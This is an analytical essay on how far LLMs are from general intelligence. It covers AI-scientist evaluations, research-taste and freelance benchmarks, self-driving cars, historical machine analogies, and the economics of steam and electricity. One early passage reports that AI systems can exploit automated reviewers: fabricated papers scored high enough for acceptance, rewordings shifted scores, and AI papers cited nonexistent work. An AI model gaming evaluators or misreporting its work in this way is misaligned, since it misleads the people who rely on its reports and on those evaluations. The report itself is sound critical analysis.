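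*Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) compared systems that carry out a research project and write the paper without human help. Four of them, including two versions of Sakana AI's AI Scientist, each wrote papers from the same 15 research proposals, for a total of 60. The comparison also included 15 papers by FARS, a commercial system whose developer had published the proposals. Three LLMs (GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude) scored all 75 papers from 1 to 5. The FARS papers averaged between 2.14 and 2.47, and the other systems' papers between 1.00 and 1.87.

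These are low marks, but FARS had the advantage of working on its own company's proposals, and the first version of Sakana's system dates from 2024. The bigger problem is that the marking may be unreliable. Gemini and Claude ranked the papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.91, but GPT-5.4's agreement with them was only about 0.32. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* treats the high correlation as a sign that automated evaluation is reliable, but two judges can make the same mistakes, and GPT-5.4 apparently applied different standards.

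By September a system called ScientistTwo seemed to have solved the problem. According to *ScientistTwo* (2026), 72.1% of its papers met the acceptance standard of an automated reviewer from Stanford. Its papers also scored higher on average than human-written papers accepted by two leading conferences. The July and September results come from different systems and reviewers, so they can't show how much AI systems improved at research over the summer.

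Nor does a high score from such a reviewer mean that the paper is good. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that its reviewer had a balanced accuracy of 66% on recent papers, where a coin toss gets 50%. That is about as good as human reviewers, who often disagree too. Suppose that one paper in 20 is good and that the reviewer is right about 66% of the good papers and 66% of the bad ones. Among the papers it accepts, the share of good ones is

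$$\frac{0.05\times0.66}{0.05\times0.66+0.95\times0.34}\approx 9\%.$$

The reviewer improves the odds that an accepted paper is good, but a laboratory that trained a model on its verdicts would still mostly reward bad papers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites evidence that AI systems can exploit the gap between a reviewer's verdict and a paper's quality. In one set of tests, automated reviewers gave fabricated papers scores high enough for acceptance. In another, rewriting papers changed their scores even though the reported content stayed the same. Automated reviewers also focused more on technical validity than on novelty, which is harder to check.

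*FARS* (2026) explains that the system's developers recruited human experts to review its papers because automated reviewers aren't designed to notice citations to nonexistent papers or methods that differ from the code. Experts have been harsher than automated reviewers in at least one case, where Kirgis and colleagues' experts rejected papers by agents that had done all the engineering.

A researcher also has to decide which projects are worth starting. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can do this in *TASTE*, which gives a model two proposals for AI safety research and asks it to pick the better one. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time. The paper estimates that people would agree with those labels 77% of the time, so experts differ among themselves and we should not expect any model to reach 100%.

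With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model may have had very little of this ability. In November, Wang (2026) tested three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and Astra scored below it. Luck could explain Astra's lower score unless it was under about 40%, so it isn't good evidence of a decline. But models showed no visible improvement in choosing between research proposals during a year of spectacular mathematics, which is about the clearest evidence that Marcus's side has.

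### Freelance projects

The best evidence against Marcus comes from the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture and animation. It measures how often evaluators judge an agent's work at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025, when *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.

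No proof checker can grade an animation, so this is a large improvement in work that someone has to judge by eye. It also fits the calculation about fallible judges, because a competent architect's drawing is ordinary professional work, and a judge who is right most of the time can teach a model a lot about such work.

The index still leaves out much of what a freelancer does. Each project starts after the client has decided what to buy and written it down, so the index doesn't test whether a model can win the contract or notice that the client needs something else. Claude also failed on nearly three in five projects, and a business that can't tell in advance which ones will fail has to check them all.

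It is also unclear where the improvement came from. Better reasoning from mathematics and code may have helped, as may practice on projects like these, better software for handling images and files, or more computing power. In Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each score about 21%, half of Fable 5.2's score. Astra's excellent performance in physics therefore did not carry over very far to freelance projects.

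### Why the abilities are so uneven

In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that a person who is good at one skill is usually good at similar ones, but LLMs often aren't. Apple researchers, for example, added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The total is 190, but a solver that treats every number as relevant will subtract the five small ones. All the models tested did substantially worse on the altered problems.

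Her essay predates the autumn's proofs, and newer models may well solve the problem about Oliver's kiwis. But the pattern still appears in later models. GPT-6.2 Astra solved nearly every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle but did no better than chance at judging research proposals, and Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording an instruction could still disrupt agents' performance.

Mitchell also explains why benchmark scores can make models look better than they are. The answers may be in the training data. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. A model can also reach the right answer for the wrong reason. One network learned to recognise cancerous skin lesions partly by detecting rulers in the images, because doctors often put a ruler next to a lesion that worried them.

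Neither objection applies to the proofs of 2026. The answer to an unsolved problem could not have been in the training data, and a lucky guess would not pass a kernel that checks every step. But another of her points does apply. We trust exams because we know what else a person who passes them can usually do. A person who had proved the Riemann hypothesis could probably plan a wedding, or learn how within a week. With an LLM, we have to test such other abilities separately.

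Mitchell attributes the unevenness to intrinsic limits of LLMs, which learn by predicting words and don't explore the world as people do. That may be part of it, but a simpler explanation for much of the evidence is that laboratories have trained models hardest on tasks that are easy to check. If so, models could improve at their weaker tasks as laboratories find better ways to judge that work, and the rise in the freelance scores suggests that some laboratories already have.

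### Cars and the physical world

LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. He uses the example to argue that people have a model of the physical world that machines lack.

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, gives more than half a million driverless rides a week. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). A company's study of its own safety deserves some caution, but the difference and the number of miles are both large.

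A teenager who drives for 20 hours at 30 miles an hour covers about 600 miles. Waymo's cars have driven 450,000 times as far, although most of those miles were driven in ordinary service, not for training. The teenager has also spent 16 or 17 years learning how objects and people move. Even so, LeCun is clearly right that people learn to drive with much less practice than these cars. But Waymo's cars crash less often than experienced drivers, while new teenage drivers crash more often. A system that needs far more practice than a person can still become the better driver, as chess programs became the better players.

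Driving is only partly checkable. Crashes are easy to recognise, but causing thousands of them for training data would be unacceptable, so developers rely on simulators and long records of ordinary driving. Neither helps much with situations that nobody thought to simulate. On 11 November, California barred Waymo from freeways after several cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

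A teenager would probably understand what a row of patrol cars meant without ever having practised it. That supports LeCun's argument, though one incident doesn't show how often people do equally foolish things. Copying one driver into thousands of cars also has a drawback. Waymo's mistakes took its whole fleet off the freeways, whereas a teenager who makes a mistake is the only one to lose a licence.

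Waymo spent many years building a specialised driving system with its own sensors, rather than training an LLM on proofs. Its success is evidence that AI can master a physical task with enough effort, but it does not show that success in mathematics carries over to driving, and it is weak evidence about whether LLMs will master physical tasks.

### Which kinds of transfer have been shown

"Transfer" can mean that one method works in many fields, or that training in one field makes a model better in another. The evidence for the first kind of transfer is strong wherever results can be checked well. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has worked for mathematics, software and puzzles, and METR's measurements at Anthropic suggest it is working for well-specified parts of AI research.

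The freelance results extend this to some work that only people can judge, provided the brief is clear and competent professionals do the job routinely. They don't show whether training on mathematics helped. A laboratory could test that by training two copies of one model with the same computing power, only one of them on mathematics and code, and comparing their performance on freelance projects. Without such a comparison, Clark's hope that creativity in science will spread to everything else and Marcus's view that success with proofs won't carry over are both guesses.

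Nobody has yet shown that success in checkable tasks carries over to deciding what is worth doing. The most direct evidence on this is that models score near chance on TASTE, although its 92 pairs of proposals from a single field are a small sample. If a model that had not been trained on such proposals matched the experts about as often as other people do, that would be stronger evidence of general intelligence than solving another Millennium Prize problem.

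## Cars, roads, aircraft and rockets as analogies

No test has settled how far LLMs are from general intelligence, so people on every side compare them with older machines. Those who think LLMs can lead to general intelligence point out that early cars were slow and unreliable before they replaced the horse. Skeptics note that aircraft improved for decades and never took anyone to the Moon.

### What makes an analogy strong

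The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains the philosopher Mary Hesse's influential 1966 account of arguments from analogy. Such an argument uses a familiar case to draw a conclusion about a less familiar one. Hesse sorted the points of comparison into known likenesses, known differences, and open points, which hold in the familiar case and may or may not hold in the other. She called these the positive, negative and neutral analogy, terms that go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes. The argument is that the likenesses make it plausible that one of the open points also holds in the less familiar case.

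In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that, like the Earth, other planets orbit the Sun, get light from it and turn on an axis, and several have moons. He concluded that it was not unreasonable to think living creatures inhabit them. But of these similarities, only sunlight has much to do with supporting life, and Reid knew almost nothing about the planets' air or temperature.

Counting similarities is therefore a poor way to judge an analogy. In another example, "has the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among lines. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but nobody would expect lines of the same length to do so.

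Hesse required the similarities in an analogy to be causally connected to the feature someone wants to infer. She also ruled out an analogy if a known difference removes that connection. Critics find the causal requirement too strict. Mathematicians use analogies that involve no causes, and in 1749 Benjamin Franklin made a good prediction without knowing the cause. He listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory and inferred that metal points would attract lightning too, but his next words were "Let the experiment be made." Engineers usually know why a machine improved or stalled, so it seems fair to ask for the cause when the analogy is with machines.

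An analogy can also serve the modest purpose of showing that an idea deserves investigation. Darwin thought his comparison with animal breeding made natural selection probable only in "some very slight degree", and he then looked for evidence. Comparisons between LLMs and cars can serve the same purpose, but people often want them to do more.

### Early cars and their faults

Some people argue that the faults of today's LLMs prove little, because people laughed at the first cars and cars then got better. The 2026 blog essay *This is NOT the worst LLM you'll ever use* gives some figures that fit this argument. An early Benz had a three-quarter-horsepower engine and went about 10 miles an hour, while a racehorse can reach 44. Within 20 years, by 1901, a 35-horsepower Mercedes could do 47, so it would have been badly wrong to judge the future of cars by that Benz.

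Ridicule of early cars is harder to document than opposition to them. The essay's writer is sure that people thought a car would never beat a good horse, but quotes nobody who said so. The Federal Highway Administration's *Our Nation's Highways 2026* (2026) describes many state and local laws around 1900 that restricted driving for pleasure, and some cities charged a "wheel tax".

The story shows that a machine that is bad now need not stay bad, but it is a much weaker reason to expect any particular fault to disappear. Early cars were slow because their engines were weak, and engineers knew how to build stronger engines. The analogy supports optimism about a fault in LLMs only if more work of the present kind would fix that fault too. That may be true of slips in a long calculation, but it is less clear for learning after release, where GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4. Engineers also left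 some of the car's shortcomings alone, so an ordinary car still can't climb stairs or use grass as fuel.

Another problem with lists of mocked inventions is that they leave out the ones that failed. They include the car but not Juicero, an expensive internet-connected machine for squeezing packets of juice. People made fun of it in 2017, and the company closed that year.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 inventions eventually succeed, and that people mock 60 of those and 810 of the 900 failures. A writer could fill a book with the 60 mocked successes, yet only 7% of the mocked inventions succeeded, compared with 31% of the rest. In this example, mockery is evidence that an invention will fail. If people mocked successes and failures at the same rate, it would not be evidence either way.

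### Cars and roads

Besso, in *The Old Road Is Still Crowded*, uses self-driving cars to argue that a capable machine may do badly because it has to work in a world that people arranged for something else. Self-driving taxis might do much better on roads designed mainly for machine drivers. (Waymo's trouble at a construction closure fits this.) He suggests that AI may first do well in limited "corridors" where somebody has reorganised the work around it. He also says that analogy is not proof.

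Official US figures show how long cars and horses were in use together. The vehicle counts, which include trucks, come from the Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997). The horse counts are census figures from the USDA's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925).

| Year | Motor vehicles | Horses on farms | Horses elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 8,000 | 18.3 million | 2.9 million |
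| 1910 | 468,500 | 19.8 million | 3.2 million |
| 1920 | 9.2 million | 19.8 million | 1.7 million |
| 1930 | 26.7 million | – | – |

The number of vehicles grew 59-fold between 1900 and 1910, but the number of horses rose too. In the next decade, the number of horses outside farms, many of which pulled carts and carriages in towns, fell by almost half. The number on farms hardly fell, because cars can't pull ploughs and replacing farm horses required tractors. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, puts farm horses and mules together at almost 26 million in 1920, about 19.1 million in 1930 and under 3.4 million in 1958. Even in 1940 there was only one tractor for every four farms, and many small cotton and tobacco growers never had enough land to justify buying one.

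The roads changed more in quality than in length. In 1904 the first national count found 2.15 million miles of public road outside towns, only 7% of it improved, usually with gravel. The Office of Public Roads' *Public Roads in the United States in 1909* defined an improved road more exactly, as one that had been graded, drained and given a firm surface. Total mileage grew by only about 3% between 1921 and 1930, according to Cain's *Mileage of public roads and streets, by jurisdiction*. But from 1923 to 1930, state highway departments built about 162,000 miles of surfaced road, based on the sum of yearly figures in Cain's *Mileage built by state highway departments, by road type*. That is more than all the improved road counted in 1904, although some of it probably replaced older surfaces.

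Cars needed roads, but people didn't wait for new roads before buying cars. Congress passed its first major road-funding act in 1916, when Americans had already registered 3.6 million vehicles. The Federal Highway Administration's *Chart VMT-421* estimates that they drove 100 million miles in 1900 and about 30.7 billion in 1917, while the length of the road network grew by about a quarter. In 1900 nearly all cars were in major cities, which already had streets. The growing number of motorists then presumably made it easier to get money for roads elsewhere.

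If LLMs follow this pattern, people will use them first where the equivalent of streets already exists, as programmers have done, and demand from those users will help pay for the rest. This is slightly more hopeful than Besso's picture, in which the surroundings change first. Unlike a car, which can't lay gravel, an LLM can write some of the software that connects it to a company's records, though nobody knows yet how much time that saves.

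All of this concerns usefulness. Cars were transforming the country by 1930, although they still couldn't climb stairs any better than in 1900. LLMs could similarly transform most offices without ever learning a new job the way a person does.

### Top speed

*This is NOT the worst LLM you'll ever use* mainly uses the car to argue against LLM enthusiasts. Its title contradicts the popular saying that today's model is the worst you will ever use. Top speeds rose from 47 miles an hour in 1901 to 119 in 1927 and 240 in 1993, but the 2026 record is only 308, and that car needed an engine of about 3,000 horsepower. Because of speed limits, even a top speed of 130 is irrelevant to a commute. The essay concludes that LLMs are reaching a similar limit, because good data is running out and ten times more computing power may add only a few points to a benchmark score.

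The cause of the car's slowdown is well understood. At high speed, most of the engine's power goes into pushing air aside, and the power this takes is

$$P=\tfrac{1}{2}\rho\, C_d A\, v^3,$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $C_d$ and $A$ describe the shape and size of the car, and $v$ is its speed. Doubling the speed takes eight times the power. The 1927 car had 265 horsepower, so the 2026 car has about 11 times as much, which by this formula should make it 2.25 times as fast, or 267 miles an hour. A better shape can account for most of the rest.

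LLMs face something like air resistance. Under OpenAI's scaling law, ten times the computing power cuts a model's prediction error by only about 11%. But computation has become exponentially cheaper for decades, while engine power has not, and a small drop in errors can let a model finish much longer tasks. From late 2024, laboratories also got large improvements by training models to reason at length. The comparison is a decent reason to expect that each gain from size alone will take more computing power than the last, but not that the gains are about to end.

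The speed-limit argument is about what people need. The essay is right that GPT-4 could already write a polite email and that more data won't improve it much. But GPT-4 could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis, and proofs have no equivalent of a speed limit. The essay also seems wrong to say that this argument is what LeCun means by a dead end. LeCun objects to what LLMs learn from and how they learn it, and he could be right even if every benchmark score kept rising.

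Whether cars levelled off depends on what you measure. US registrations fell from 26.7 million in 1930 to 24.2 million in 1933, and a forecaster could have drawn an S-shaped curve that ended there. But the Depression caused the fall, and by 2024 Americans had 298 million vehicles. Someone who expects LLMs to level off like cars has to choose between top speed and registrations as the comparison, and the history of cars doesn't show which is right.

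### The first step to the Moon

Comparisons with flight are about whether the work leads to general intelligence at all. Hubert Dreyfus used one in 1965, long before he called symbolic AI a degenerating programme. He had noticed that AI researchers of his day succeeded early with easy cases and then got stuck. In machine translation, for example, they quickly built a mechanical dictionary, but after ten years and about $16 million of government money they still had no program that translated well.

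The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had explained what went wrong there. Researchers solved many problems in the first year and assumed that the few remaining ones were similar, but those were the hard ones. Dreyfus later credited him with coining "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of treating an early success as the first in a series of steps that ends at the goal. Two leading researchers, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree had made progress toward the Moon, a comparison people now often make with a ladder instead of a tree.

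The logic is sound, because a method can improve for years and never reach its goal. Someone who climbs a 30-metre tree gets closer to the Moon, but by less than a ten-millionth of the distance. Similarly, rising test scores don't by themselves prove that LLMs will become generally intelligent.

But the story persuades people because everyone knows that the Moon is far away and trees are short. Nobody has comparable measurements for LLMs. A person three metres up a ladder looks the same whether the ladder is meant to reach the Moon or a roof. Anyone who applies the story to LLMs therefore assumes the distance that the argument was supposed to establish. Enthusiasts who say that LLMs are "most of the way there" assume a short distance, with no better justification.

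Developments since 1965 support Dreyfus's view of AI's methods better than his view of how far AI was from its goal. He listed four areas in which AI had stagnated: games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, judges that neural networks now outperform people in all of them except problem solving. LLMs have since solved famous problems in mathematics. Dreyfus had mocked a 1960 forecast that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Machines did eventually prove such theorems, but decades later than forecast.

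Researchers built these systems mostly with neural networks, and did not develop them from the programs that Dreyfus criticised. A critic can therefore be right that a method is a dead end even when the goal is closer than it looks, and LeCun could be in that position now.

### Towers, balloons and a missing law

Carlini tells a longer version of the story. Building taller towers gets you closer to the Moon, and a hot-air balloon goes far higher than any tower, but eventually you need a rocket to get there. Perhaps early machine learning was the tower, and deep neural networks are the balloon. Carlini used to believe something like this.

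He changed his mind because physics explains why towers and balloons fail. A balloon rises only while it weighs less than the air it pushes aside, and 100 kilometres up the air is less than a millionth as dense as at sea level. Anyone can calculate this without a test flight. Nobody has found such a law for LLMs. Even a real physical limit may apply only to one component. A computer could never have fitted a million vacuum tubes into a square inch, but that limit stopped mattering when transistors replaced the tubes.

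His reply removes the best part of the analogy, but it doesn't show that LLMs have no ceiling. A balloonist who had never heard of air pressure would also have known of no law against reaching the Moon. Carlini accepts this. In 2025 he still believed that something fundamental would stop LLMs from improving exponentially, though he admitted he had no idea what. He also wondered whether, after a trend has held across six orders of magnitude, the burden of proof should fall on the person who expects three more or the person who doesn't.

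### Aircraft and rockets

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI* (2020), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, compares AI with aircraft and human-level intelligence with the Moon. Aircraft are a better comparison than trees because they improved enormously and were extremely useful. But wings need air, so no amount of further improvement would have taken an airliner to the Moon. In surveys, Brooks usually predicts that human-level AI will take ten or twenty times longer than the next most pessimistic expert predicts.

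Brooks admits that he "started with the beliefs" and found the analogy afterwards. Many people who argue from analogy probably do the same, though few say so. We should therefore treat the aircraft analogy as an explanation of his beliefs and look elsewhere for reasons to hold them.

The most interesting part of his post is about ignorance. Two hundred years ago, he writes, nobody could have given a convincing argument about whether chemical rockets would reach the Moon, because nobody understood how the energy of chemical reactions compares with the Earth's gravity. The rocket equation shows how much depended on this. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at speed $u$ and the rocket has to gain speed $\Delta v$, its mass with fuel, $m_0$, and its mass without, $m_1$, must satisfy

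$$\frac{m_0}{m_1}=e^{\Delta v/u}.$$

A rocket must reach about 11.2 kilometres a second to escape the Earth, and burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second. The rocket must therefore start out about 13 times as heavy as it ends, which is difficult but possible. If the Earth's gravity required twice the escape speed, the ratio would be about 160, and at three times the speed it would be about 2,000. An astronomer in 1820 could have calculated the escape speed, but nobody then knew the exhaust speed, and nobody today knows the equivalent of either number for general intelligence.

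This is a good argument for being unsure, but Brooks draws a more confident conclusion from it. He writes that human-level intelligence will be out of reach for "a long, long time" and that we surely won't fly there on winged aircraft. If we don't know how hard the problem is, we don't know that it will take long. We also don't know that today's AI corresponds to the aircraft. Rockets, the right technology, already existed in 1820 as fireworks, and they looked much less promising than balloons. We can't tell from the analogy whether an LLM is more like an airliner or a firework. Brooks also wrote this in December 2020, two years before ChatGPT and long before the reasoning models.

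The history of flight doesn't fit the idea of a dead end very well either. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas, all aircraft makers, built the three stages of the rocket that took people to the Moon. Their aircraft could never have gone there, but their skills and factories proved useful for building the rocket. If LLMs are like aircraft in this sense, a different system must reach general intelligence, but the work on LLMs will still have helped. Aircraft also changed travel and war without leaving the atmosphere, so Brooks's analogy is no reason to expect small effects from AI.

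A rocket program can end for lack of money even when the rockets work. Carlini points out that NASA's share of the federal budget rose from 0.1% in 1958 to about 4% seven years later. The share then halved within five years, and nobody repeated the landings of 1969 to 1972 in the five decades that followed, although a sensible person in the 1960s might have expected a Moon base soon. Training LLMs also depends on spending that can't keep multiplying forever. But the analogy is weak because Moon landings earned nothing directly, while AI companies have paying customers. Whether those customers will pay enough is a question about company accounts, which people can check without the analogy. The other comparisons also depend on assumptions that people could test directly.

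| Analogy | Conclusion people draw | Assumption that does the work | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early cars were poor and then improved | Present faults of LLMs prove little | More work of the same kind will fix these faults | Whether faults that critics name in advance shrink over several generations of models |
| Cars needed roads, fuel and rules | LLMs will become useful only as their surroundings change | The surroundings hold LLMs back more than their abilities do | Results from firms that use the same model, with and without reorganised work |
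| Top speeds levelled off | LLMs will soon stop improving much | Something like air resistance limits LLMs, and no new method gets round it | Gains in ability per tenfold rise in computing power, on tasks that testers choose beforehand |
| A tree or ladder to the Moon | Rising scores don't bring general intelligence closer in any useful sense | The goal is extremely far away | Progress on the weakest abilities, such as learning after release |
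| Towers and balloons | LLMs have a ceiling below general intelligence | A law rules out LLMs as physics rules out balloons | A proof of such a limit, or a model that crosses a line its critics called final |
| Aircraft and rockets | General intelligence needs another technology and is far off | LLMs are aircraft and not early rockets | Whether a system built mainly on an LLM can learn an unfamiliar job as quickly as a person |
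| The Moon programme | Progress will stop when the money does | AI will not earn enough to pay for its own development | Developers' revenue compared with the cost of each new generation |

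## How historians and economists judge general-purpose technologies

Economic historians also compare AI with older machines, but they use records of horsepower, prices and output to work out when a technology raised productivity, by how much and in how many industries. Steam and electricity both took decades to have much effect. Whether AI will take as long depends partly on what caused those delays.

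### Why both sides may hold back

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's 1995 article on general-purpose technologies gave economists their three criteria, and it also explains how such a technology spreads. A better electric motor makes it more profitable to invent machine tools that use one. Better machine tools then increase the demand for motors, which makes it more profitable to improve the motor again. If $V(z,T)$ is the total value of a core technology of quality $z$ and an application of quality $T$, their claim is that

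$$\frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial z\,\partial T}>0,$$

which means that progress on either side raises the return to progress on the other.

Two companies can both pass up investments that would profit them together, because neither wants to invest first. Suppose a motor maker can spend $6 million on a better motor, and a textile company can spend $6 million on looms designed for it. Either improvement alone is worth $4 million, both together are worth $20 million, and the companies split the value equally. If both invest, each receives $10 million and makes a profit of $4 million. If only one invests, it receives $2 million, a net loss of $4 million.

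How the value is split also matters. If the motor maker gets only a quarter of it, the maker receives $5 million even when both invest, so it won't spend the $6 million, although the two investments would bring a total profit of $8 million. Another problem arises when many industries use the motor. A textile company that buys it gives the maker a reason to improve it, which also helps printers and sawmills, but the textile company has no reason to consider their benefit. A big early customer can get investment started, as the US military did by buying early semiconductors.

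AI developers are clearly investing without waiting for others. If the mechanism applies to AI in 2026, the companies that use AI are more likely to be underinvesting than those that develop it.

### Electricity and the factory

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that you could see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, replied in 1990 with *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a short article suggesting that someone in 1900 could have made the same joke about electricity.

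*The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes David's dates and figures. The electric lamp dated from 1879 and the first central power stations from 1881, so an observer in 1900 was about as far in time from those inventions as David's readers were from the first memory chips and microprocessors. At the turn of the century, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery. Neither share reached half until around 1920.

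Manufacturers had designed their factories around the steam engine. One engine turned long steel shafts under the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts ran from the shafts to the machines, as Devine explains in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). The shafts turned all day even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. The first owners to switch to electricity kept the shafts and belts and replaced the engine with a large motor. One motor at a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms.

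In the next arrangement, called group drive, several smaller motors each turned a short shaft for a group of machines. The largest gains came with unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. Wires can go almost anywhere, so owners could arrange the machines in the order the work was done and alter one department without stopping the others. The walls no longer had to support heavy shafting, so a new factory could be a light, single-storey building.

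Owners had a sensible reason to be slow to switch. Suppose a steam-driven factory costs $10,000 a year to run and an electric one costs $5,000, and either building costs another $8,000 a year in interest and depreciation. A new company saves $5,000 a year by choosing electricity. But an owner who already has a steam-driven factory must pay for that building either way. A new electric factory would cost this owner $13,000 a year and save only the $10,000 spent on running the old one, so it makes sense to wait until the old building wears out.

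Cheaper electricity from about 1914 and a good climate for investment in the 1920s finally made many new factories worthwhile. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) compared the growth of American manufacturing output with that of the labour and capital used to produce it. Productivity by this measure had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, so the cause was probably common to most of them.

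They shared more than electricity, though. After 1920, hourly wages in industry were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than ten years earlier, mostly because the war and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe. David and Wright argue that employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers for longer. Henry Ford's assembly methods were also spreading at the time. In his 1990 article, David found that growth in the capacity of factory motors statistically accounted for about half of the speed-up in manufacturing. This is only a correlation, since industries that bought many motors probably also had newer buildings.

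On David's timeline, LLMs are at a very early stage. ChatGPT is four years old and the transformer is nine. In 1889, eight years after the first central stations, electric motors supplied about a quarter of 1% of the power in American factories, according to Devine's figures. Measured by number of users, LLMs have spread far faster. A better comparison would be the share of work that companies have reorganised around LLMs, but that is much harder to measure.

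### Steam's small beginning

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam added to the growth of British output per worker. His method, growth accounting, gives the contribution as roughly

$$s\times g+e,$$

where $s$ is the share of national income earned by steam engines, $g$ is the yearly growth in steam power per worker, and $e$ is the saving from making steam power itself cheaper.

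Steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year both from 1800 to 1830 and from 1870 to 1910. In the first period, steam engines accounted for only 0.4% of national income, so they added 0.004 × 3.9, or about 0.02 percentage points, to annual growth. In the later period their share was 2.2%, which gives 0.09 points, and cheaper steam power added another 0.05. A technology can therefore grow quickly for decades and still do little for the economy because its share of national income is small.

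| Period | Factory and mine engines | Railways | Total, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

By Crafts's estimate, steam's main effect on growth came about 80 years after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, compared with a lag of about 40 years for electricity. Early engines were expensive to run. The Newcomen engine burned 30 pounds of coal to do work that took 12.5 pounds in Watt's engine and only 5 in the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century. In 1800 British water wheels still supplied more than three times as much power as steam.

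These figures leave out gains that steam may have caused elsewhere, for instance by letting factories gather in large cities. They also don't show how much slower growth would have been without steam, because people would have invested in something else. The indirect gains can be large. A similar calculation for American electricity in the 1920s gives about 0.14 points a year, or 0.37 with an estimate of indirect gains such as better factory layouts.

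Computing and communications equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth from 1974 to 1990, the period that prompted Solow's joke. That was more than steam added at its peak. From 1996 to 2001 the contribution rose to about 1.8 points a year, and labour productivity grew by 2.4% a year, up from 1.4% in the earlier period. David's comparison had suggested such an improvement, though he hadn't said when it would come. It faded in the following decade.

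The length of each delay depends on the starting date, which is quite flexible. The delays seem to be getting shorter, from about 80 years for steam to 40 for electricity and perhaps 25 for the microprocessor, and extending the series would put AI's main effect in the 2030s. But steam took about 140 years if the count starts with Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, and computers took about 50 if it starts with the first electronic computers of the 1940s.

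### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay may come from how statisticians measure output. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that companies must invest in things like retraining and new procedures before they benefit from a general-purpose technology. Statisticians count the hours employees spend on this work, but mostly don't count the results as output, so productivity looks too low at first. Later the company benefits from this uncounted investment, and productivity growth looks too high. On a graph, the dip followed by a rise looks a bit like the letter J.

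A hypothetical company has 100 employees, each of whom produces one unit a year. For the first two years, ten of them stop producing and work out how to use AI. In the third year, those ten return to production.

| Year | Units produced | Reorganisation, valued at its cost | Official output per employee | Output per employee with reorganisation counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
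| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3, if it works | 115 | 0 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 3, if it fails | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The company gives up 20 units and then gains 15 a year, so it makes up the loss after 16 months. An economist who knew nothing about the reorganisation would credit all 15 extra units to better technology. If the company needs a return of 15% a year on the 20 units it invested, 3 of the extra units are an ordinary return on investment, and only 12 are a real gain in efficiency.

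Suppose a tenth of all companies start this process each year and all succeed. Official productivity for the whole economy is 1% below its starting level in the first year and 2% below in the second, and it passes that level in the fourth. The dip is shallow and short because most companies are either carrying on as before or already finished. A long slump would need much larger costs or a longer wait.

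Elhanan Helpman and Trajtenberg had described a similar cycle in the 1990s. In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, each new general-purpose technology prompts companies to invest in compatible equipment and methods, and output may grow slowly or even fall until enough of these exist. Devine's figures for American factories offer some support: manufacturing output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half in ten years. Owners who added motors to existing shafts contributed to the fall, but so did manufacturers' other purchases over those 40 years.

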